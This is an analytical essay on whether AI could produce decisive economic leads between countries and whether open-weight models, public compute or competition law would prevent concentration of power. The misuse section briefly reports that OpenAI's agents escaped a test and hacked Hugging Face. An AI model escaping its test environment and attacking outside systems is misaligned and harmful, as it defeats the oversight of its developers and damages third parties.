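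Sytsma bases the upper limit of 0.50 on an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He supposes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast, that half of it would improve technology in general, and that a quarter of the extra speed would survive copying:

1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53

The last figure is a guess, and if only a twentieth of the extra speed remained after copying, the limit would be about 0.1. The calculation also estimates how much the gap would grow each year, but the model multiplies λx by the gap's current size. With λx at 0.5, a gap of 1 grows by 0.5 in a year, as the calculation implies, but a gap of 4 grows by 2. So large leads widen faster in the simulations than the estimate justifies, and small ones widen more slowly.

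Sytsma acknowledges that no historical data support the ranges for β and ρ, which both run from 0 to 1. These ranges also favour the leader, since even when λx is negative, about six in seven draws would pass the test for a widening lead if hardware were plentiful. In the simulations, fewer than half of these leads widened, which suggests that hardware shortages helped followers more often than leaders.

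### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested two policies that a follower might adopt once the leader was five times as rich. The first, which he calls full-stack denial, combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains. Its medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, makes the hardware bottleneck two fifths stronger, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02.

The second, ecosystem containment, uses standards and procurement rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. It cuts ρ by a fifth and β by a tenth, and lowers λz by 0.02. The weak versions of both policies make half these changes, and the strong versions one and a half times as much. The table gives the share of hundredfold leads that each policy prevented within the 20 years:

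| Policy | Strength | λx positive | λx negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Even when denial didn't prevent a hundredfold lead, it could delay one. On average, the medium version delayed it by about five years if λx was negative, but by less than one year if λx was positive.

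Denial does badly against self-improving AI partly because Sytsma gave it so little effect on λx. Even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06, while positive values of λx average about 0.25. A policy that stopped the leader from automating its research might do much better. The results for a negative λx are also less certain than they look, because they come from only about 80 runs.

Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with a positive λx, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold leads if the follower started early enough. It fits the other runs less well, since strong denial at a fivefold gap prevented three times as many leads as weak denial. Starting early would also be hard, because the follower would have to act before it knew whether the lead would last.

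Sytsma also does not model how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would impose these controls, or how the leader might retaliate. China's hold over rare earths shows that a follower can have real leverage, but a leader with much better AI might find substitutes. Sytsma warns American officials that denying China frontier models may not be enough, because China could gain a lasting economic lead by deploying somewhat worse AI more widely and building more infrastructure.

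### Simplifications

In the model, AI can replace human workers perfectly and never escapes its owner's control. The two economies make the same single good, save a fixed share of their income, and don't trade or go to war with each other. There are no other countries, so the model leaves out the possibility that a third country, such as the Netherlands, could refuse to sell the leader its lithography machines.

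Sytsma's appendix considers the case where AI is an imperfect substitute for people. While people still do much of the work, deploying more AI adds less to output, so a deployment gap produces a smaller income gap. This effect fades as AI takes over the economy. He finds no general rule for whether imperfect substitution would make a decisive lead more or less likely.

The assumption that the λs are fixed matters more. It means the follower closes the same percentage of a gap each year, whether it is 10 percent behind or a hundred times poorer. Sytsma notes that if copying got stronger as the gap grew, a lead that would otherwise widen forever could settle at a large but finite size. In the example with β and ρ at 0.3, suppose the percentage of each gap closed per year rose by 5 points for every unit of the gap's size. The technology and deployment gaps would stop growing at 2, leaving the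 leader about 55 times as rich. If the effect were twice as strong, they would stop at 1, and the leader would be about seven times as rich.

But if leaks and spying stayed at a human pace, as Kokotajlo argued in the discussion of Forethought's essay, copying might do less to narrow the lead just when the lead was growing fastest.

### Self-improvement that helps rivals too

Self-improving AI is also less likely to produce a positive λx than the simulations suggest, because its discoveries might spread. If rivals learned enough from each discovery, a developer could achieve the self-sustaining acceleration described in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* without pulling ahead.

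Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes rivals in his model. He starts with a single developer and defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and integration, and σ is how much harder the next gain becomes. For example, if a gain could make research 6 percent more productive, half of that benefit survived, and the next gain was 2 percent harder, R would be 1.5. Gains amplify themselves when R is above 1 and fade when R is below 1.

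When there are several developers, they also benefit from each other's gains. Suppose two identical developers each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's gains. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they can, because their combined R is 1.1. The gap between them still closes, because it depends on the difference between the two numbers, which is 0.3 and therefore below 1. If each had an R of 1.3 and got only 0.1 from the other, the difference would be 1.2, and the lead would widen.

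In Burtsev's model, an intelligence explosion makes one country dominant only if that country keeps most of the benefit of its own discoveries. Sytsma's λx covers both self-improvement and copying, so a forecast of rapid AI progress isn't enough to show that λx would be positive.

Burtsev also gives reasons to doubt that λx would stay the same for 20 years. As discoveries get harder to make, even a strong feedback loop can fade unless someone finds a new approach. In his reference case, σ is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit of the current approach and 10 four fifths of the way there. If the realised benefit, χa, stayed at 6, R would fall from 3 to 1.5 and then to 0.6. The lead might widen quickly for a few years and then start to close.

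In Burtsev's basic model, more computing power would speed up progress but wouldn't change R. Each gain would still have to go into a new AI system before it could help with research, which limits the speed of amplification. With an R of 1.5 and six months between systems, gains could double no faster than about once every ten months. A leader might therefore gain more from shortening its development cycle than from buying more chips.

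### Gaps that open without better AI

A country can also fall behind while using the same technology as the leader. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, written for the International Monetary Fund, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) model a rich country and a developing one. Their model assumes that robots can do most human work and that the only basic difference between the countries is the rich one's higher productivity.

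When robots improve, a rich country gains more than a poor one because it already uses more of them. Its higher wages make it more profitable to replace workers, and it has more of the other machinery that robots need. Alonso and colleagues find that investment may then flow from the poor country to the rich one, reducing the poor country's GDP for a time. If robots replace only unskilled workers, a country with many such workers may lose permanently, because the price of its exports falls relative to its imports.

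This model is about poor countries rather than rivals of similar strength, but it shows why copying the leader's AI may not be enough. If China matched American software, it might still fall behind or pull ahead, depending on which country's firms had better reasons to use it.

What people want from AI also affects how long a lead in computing power matters. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes tasks with a ceiling on useful performance from those where better performance is always more valuable. Speech transcription, for example, has a ceiling, because once a system makes no mistakes, a bigger one adds nothing. As chips and algorithms improve, a developer with a modest budget can reach that ceiling too, though the paper warns that this may take a long time. In a contest such as hacking, where each side tries to outdo the other, the developer with the most chips could stay ahead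 indefinitely. Sytsma assumes a single good, which leaves out this difference between tasks.

### Leads measured in months

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on whether countries can risk slowing their AI development, measures a lead in time rather than income. It distinguishes the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. A follower nine months behind might need only four months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it could copy the leader's finished work. In the paper's model, copying determines the catch-up time, and the leader's own speed determines whether it stays in front.

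A leader could therefore stay ahead for years and still be unable to pause safely for six months. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, in which America would use its lead to stop and make its AI safe.

Measuring the lead in time also shows how extreme a hundredfold lead is. A follower that repeated the leader's path exactly nine months later would fall a hundredfold behind only if both economies were doubling about every 41 days. If growth were slower, the delay would have to lengthen for the gap to become that large. Sytsma's equations don't distinguish between a fixed delay and a lengthening one, though a follower would need to know which it faced. It might tolerate a fixed delay if it expected growth to slow eventually, but not a delay that kept getting longer.

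### Rivals that interfere

A follower would have time to do more than restrict trade, because even the fastest hundredfold leads in Sytsma's simulations took about three years to develop. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the race between the United States and China as another prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries choose sabotage even though cooperation would bring the fastest growth. Sabotage could slow the leader well before it became five times as rich, though it would do some harm to both countries.

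In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting lead could itself drive a dangerous race. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than concentrate on winning the race or limiting its pace.

Rivals might also agree to hold back. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, which Sytsma co-wrote, each country first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, then repeatedly chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A country that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is complying. The threat of punishment also weakens as AGI approaches, because little time is left to punish a cheat. At that point, only measures that tie a country's position after AGI to its earlier conduct might still deter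 cheating, and countries would have to set them up in advance.

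## Whether open models would prevent a concentration of power

In Burtsev's model, a lead closes if rivals benefit enough from each other's discoveries. One of the most direct ways to share a discovery is to publish an AI model's weights, so that others can run, study and retrain it. Many technology companies argue that open-weight models would stop any one company or government from controlling advanced AI. Critics answer that people would still need chips, electricity and factories to use a free model on a large scale.

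### The case for open release

If only one company had AGI, it could charge customers nearly everything the AI was worth to them, refuse to serve a whole country, or change how the AI behaved without telling anyone. If it published the weights, customers could run their own copies, and the company would lose this control.

A free model also lowers prices for people who never use it. Suppose a job is worth $130 to a customer when done by the best closed model and $100 when done by a free model, which costs $10 to run. The closed supplier could charge up to $130 if the free model didn't exist. But because the customer can gain $90 by using the free model, the supplier can charge no more than $40.

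The bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90 percent by moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week* reports that open-weight models processed over 71 percent of the text on a service run by the software company Vercel in September 2026, up from 7 percent at the end of 2025. But closed models still received about 77 percent of the spending there. Vercel's customers are mostly developers, and large companies seem to have switched less. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88 percent of American enterprises' AI use through online services.

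Governments can also cut off access to closed models. When the United States restricted Anthropic's best models in June 2026, researchers and executives from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom protested that the ban was hurting efforts to protect the internet (The Independent, *Cyber security experts warn White House of 'dangerous' Anthropic ban*, 2026). Users with their own copy of an open model could have kept working. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* similarly argues that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with its own citizens' access to information.

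Kimi K3, the Chinese model that came close to the American frontier in July 2026, prompted a campaign to protect open release, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The campaign's main statement was an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure, which attackers could breach and outsiders couldn't inspect. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia and, later, OpenAI. The French developer Mistral also signed.

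Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, went further in August, saying in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about the other risks people discuss. In an essay published the same day, he argued that the courts would be unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He made the same argument about hackers and businesses.

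### Who withholds their best models

Zuckerberg made a similar case in 2024, when Meta was releasing its best models openly. He wrote that open release would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* reproduces a passage in which he explained that Meta could afford this because it didn't make its money by selling access to models. Fortune (2025) pointed out that even then he left open the possibility of stopping.

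In April 2026 Meta launched its flagship model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights. It partly changed course in August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that can run on a personal computer, and promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, although OpenAI released some open-weight models in 2025, according to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*. OpenAI and Google withhold their strongest models even though both signed the July letter supporting open release.

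Most of the leading open models are Chinese. Leicht wrote in 2026 that Chinese companies seemed to be giving up open release, perhaps to close the gap in money and chips with their American rivals. But Moonshot and Z.ai still released open models that summer, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August, according to a timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026). In the September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on a leading index were closed and the next four were open.

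Open release works best as a check on a first mover if the strongest model is open. A serious weakness in the case for it is that the company that builds AGI first will have the most to lose by publishing it. If only the followers publish, everyone else gets AI that is some months behind the leader's. That may be enough to check the leader in a slow-growing economy, but not in one that doubles every month.

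The leader may even gain from its rivals' openness, because it can learn from what they publish while publishing nothing itself. In the earlier example from Burtsev's model, each developer had a reproduction number of 1.3 on its own and got only 0.1 from the other's gains. The lead widened because the difference, 1.2, was above 1. If both published enough to raise the 0.1 to 0.4, the difference would fall to 0.9 and the lead would close. But that calculation assumes that each learns equally from the other, which would not hold if the leader published nothing.

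According to PPC Land, a marketing news site that analysed Zuckerberg's August essay, he says the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He suggests that laboratories show the government unfinished versions of new models during training, but he doesn't propose requiring them to publish the models. Showing them to the government might reassure officials, but it wouldn't give the public any models to run.

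Open weights also give users only limited independence. Lambert distinguishes them from open-source models, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A country with a copy of Kimi K3 can use it indefinitely but can't rebuild it from scratch, and depends on Moonshot or its own researchers for a successor.

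### What it costs to run one

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights fill about 1.56 terabytes. They would fit on a cheap hard drive, but running the model at a useful speed requires enough very fast memory to hold them all at once. The model barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a program for running large models.

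The cloud company Hyperstack got Kimi K3 working on 32 H100s, an older chip. This setup costs $64 an hour, so running one copy all year would cost about $560,000. A hospital or a medium-sized manufacturer could pay this, but few individuals could. Northflank, another cloud company, says Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for serving customers.

Anyone who runs an open model on rented chips can still lose access to the chips. Under the November 2026 rule, the computing that Chinese companies can rent from a foreign data centre without an American licence is enough to run about 23 copies of Kimi K3 on Hyperstack's setup. A Chinese company with unlimited rights to a Chinese model may therefore still need American permission to run many copies of it abroad.

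In a 2024 *Nature* article on why "open" AI systems are actually closed, David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that openness alone doesn't produce real competition, because a few large companies still control the computing power, data and routes to customers that AI depends on. Big companies can also benefit from what outsiders build with their free software.

In the earlier price example, if chips became scarce and the cost of running the free model rose from $10 to $80, the customer would gain only $20 by using it. The $70 increase would go to whoever owned the chips. The closed supplier could also raise its price from $40 to $110, so the free model would do much less to hold prices down. Everyone who downloads an open model needs chips to run it, which helps explain why Nvidia supports such models.

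### The same model on ten times the chips

In his examples, Zuckerberg compares a world in which one person has superintelligence with one in which everyone does. PPC Land notes that he omits the case in between, in which everyone has access to the same AI but some people have far more computing power.

Suppose two owners both run Kimi K3. One has 160,000 B200 chips and the other has 16,000. In a test by the cloud company Lambda, one copy on 16 of these chips worked on 32 tasks at once and wrote about 298 tokens a second in total. At that rate, the two owners could do the following:

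| | Larger owner | Smaller owner |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| Copies of the model | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Tasks at once | 320,000 | 32,000 |
| Tokens a second | 3 million | 300,000 |

The larger owner has ten times as much AI labour, although both downloaded the same free model. The smaller owner can't catch up by publishing an improved model, because the larger owner can download it too.

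An owner with spare chips can also use them to work faster. In Lambda's test, each of the 32 tasks progressed at about 9 tokens a second. vLLM's developers gave a single user all of a 16-chip system and reached 370 tokens a second. They used newer chips and a second, smaller model that drafted text in advance, so the hardware doesn't explain all of the difference. But a rich owner could dedicate a set of chips to an urgent task, such as repairing a network during a cyberattack, while a poorer owner ran 32 tasks on a shared set.

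Meta's plan for paid users has the same limitation. Meta intends to give everyone free or affordable access and sell additional computing through a "dynamic auction mechanism". An auction may keep prices down when chips are plentiful, but in a shortage the richest bidders would get most of the AI labour. The developer Jeremy Daly describes the plan with the phrase "a terminal to the king's computer" in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*.

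Someone with ten times as many chips as a rival might have an even larger advantage in AI research than in ordinary work. They could run ten times as many virtual researchers and ten times as many experiments, so the need to run experiments wouldn't narrow their advantage. They could then keep the resulting models to themselves.

Open release would help more if software could still improve a great deal. Zuckerberg suggests that a self-improving AI might theoretically get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. If an owner with ten times as much hardware as its rival found such an improvement and kept it secret, it would have 1,000 times as much AI labour. Publishing the improvement would bring the ratio back down to ten, because the rival would then have the same software but still have less hardware.

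### Factories without a gatekeeper

The need for physical capital can also work against a leader in AI. If one country has the most chips and another has the most factories, an open model lets the second country use AI in its factories without the first's permission.

The earlier formula for software and physical inputs gives a rough idea of how much this could be worth. The last country in the table has ten times as many factories as the first but only a tenth as much useful AI labour, because it has lost access to good AI.

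| Country | AI labour | Factories | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Output if elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small in both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rich in chips | 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Rich in factories, with an open model | 1 | 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Rich in both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rich in factories, without good AI | 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 1 |

With an open model, the country with the factories produces as much as the country with the chips. Without one, the “factory” country's output falls by about two thirds if AI labour and factories are fairly good substitutes, and by almost nine tenths if they aren't. An open model doesn't help a small country catch up with one that is rich in both chips and factories.

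If a good open model existed, no American company could charge Davidson's German manufacturers a monopoly price for AI or forbid them from using it to compete with American factories. The manufacturers would need chips, but perhaps not many compared with everything else they needed. By Binder's estimate of server costs, the servers for ten million AI workers would cost about $33 billion, or many times more if AGI needed much more computing than a human brain.

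Poorer countries might benefit too, though more slowly. Binder argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, because many countries have enough raw materials and would no longer need a large workforce. A country with iron ore, sunshine and an open model would still have to buy its first robots and machine tools. If several countries sold them, no single supplier could stop it from starting to build an automated economy.

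Open release would also make it harder for a leader to use secret technology to outgrow everyone else. If its rivals had equally good AI, they could copy its products faster, search for the same inventions and judge more accurately what its AI could do. This would only work if they had the leader's current model, or one close to it. A leader that published an old model while secretly using a much better one could look open without giving up much of its advantage.

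China, which already manufactures far more than the United States, might gain the most from an open frontier model. Publishing AGI could then weaken an American company's monopoly but strengthen a rival state. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya criticises Anthropic for treating AI capability as dangerous only in the wrong state's hands, since Anthropic sells to American government and defence customers. The firm accepts that this position may be sound American policy, but says it is not an argument about safety.

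Amodei thinks the debate about open weights largely misses the threat from authoritarian governments. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he writes that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. Neither banning open models nor releasing American ones would prevent that. He would rather deny China powerful chips, which he considers the most direct way to keep it from building better models than the United States.

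Zuckerberg wants everyone to have superintelligence, but he also supports export controls on chips. These positions are consistent only if "everyone" excludes people in some countries, or if those people would need much less computing power to have it. The controls might prevent an authoritarian state from dominating the world, but they would also leave a larger share of AI labour under American control.

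### The risk of misuse

The usual objection to open release is that it would also give dangerous capabilities to criminals and terrorists. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and users can remove the safeguards. Amodei is particularly worried about biology. He thinks a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

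Supporters of open models reply that defenders need capable models too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. An executive quoted by Cybernews said Hugging Face used open models to defend itself because it couldn't get access to closed ones that were good enough. This argument is convincing for software, where a defender can repair a flaw in hours, but less so for biology, where people can't become immune to a virus that quickly.

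Zuckerberg says biological risks call for "additional humility" and that Meta should change its approach if harmful examples appear. But changing its approach after an attack wouldn't withdraw the model that made the attack possible. Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. If a test found that AGI was too dangerous to publish, the developer would still have it, and governments would need another way to limit the developer's power.

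### Sharing the machines themselves

Other proposals try to spread access to computing power or the income it produces. The signatories of Microsoft's letter ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to compute, as well as shared training data and tools. This has already worked on a small scale in Switzerland, where, according to Mozilla, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

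A government could guarantee basic access to AI through public compute for much less than it would spend to match the leaders. At Hyperstack's price, it could run 1,000 copies of Kimi K3 around the clock for about $560 million a year. That is about 0.4 percent of the $130 billion to $145 billion that Meta planned to invest in 2026. A programme of this size could keep AI available to hospitals, universities and small firms if a private company cut them off, but it couldn't compete with Meta to train the next frontier model.

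Competition law could reduce the difference in computing power more directly. Suppose a regulator made the larger owner in the example rent 48,000 of its chips to the smaller one at a fair price. The larger owner could then use 112,000 chips and the smaller one 64,000, which would shrink the advantage from tenfold to 1.75-fold. But the regulator would have to stop the larger owner from favouring its own work, and it would have no power over a company or government abroad. Legal action might also be too slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the court first ruled against the company in August 2024. A government that saw AI as a race might also not want to weaken its own leading company.

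Wider ownership would spread the income from AI even if production stayed in a few places. In the growth models described earlier, most of the extra income goes to whoever owns the machines, so a public fund with shares in them could pay every citizen a dividend. But paying dividends would shrink the fund's share over time. Suppose a fund owns 20 percent of all machines, private investors own the rest, and machines multiply at 0.60 a year when all the income from them is reinvested. If the fund pays out half its income and the private investors reinvest all of theirs, the fund will own only about 5 percent after five years.

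Owning shares also doesn't guarantee a say in how a company uses its AI. Zuckerberg acknowledges in his essay that Meta is founder-controlled, which means other shareholders can't outvote him. A fund would need voting rights, or laws that limited what the company could do. One reason to settle this early, which comes from Binder, is that governments have always depended on their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and would lose much of their reason to listen to them if machines did the work and the fighting. A free model on a laptop wouldn't restore citizens' bargaining power, because the government would still own the robots or tax the companies that did.

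Critics of Meta also want rules that limit what its owners can do with AI, whoever those owners are. Daly suggests independent audits, liability for harm and public money for research. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open models are important, but warns that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's. Audits and liability could restrain a company but would be much less effective against a government that controlled its own courts and army.

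An international project could spread control among governments by giving each member a fixed share of a common computing centre. This would be expensive, since Leicht estimates that a frontier programme run by allied democracies would cost $500 billion. According to Willison, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed a more limited proposal in July 2026, asking the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Such tools could slow a leader's progress without requiring anyone to share chips.

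A joint project would also put a great deal of computing power under one organisation. Zuckerberg opposes proposals that centralise superintelligence. The country that hosted the machines could also seize them in a crisis. Members could reduce this risk by putting data centres in several countries, each with its own power supply and a full copy of the weights. Any member cut off by the others could then keep running the model, but only on the chips in its own territory.
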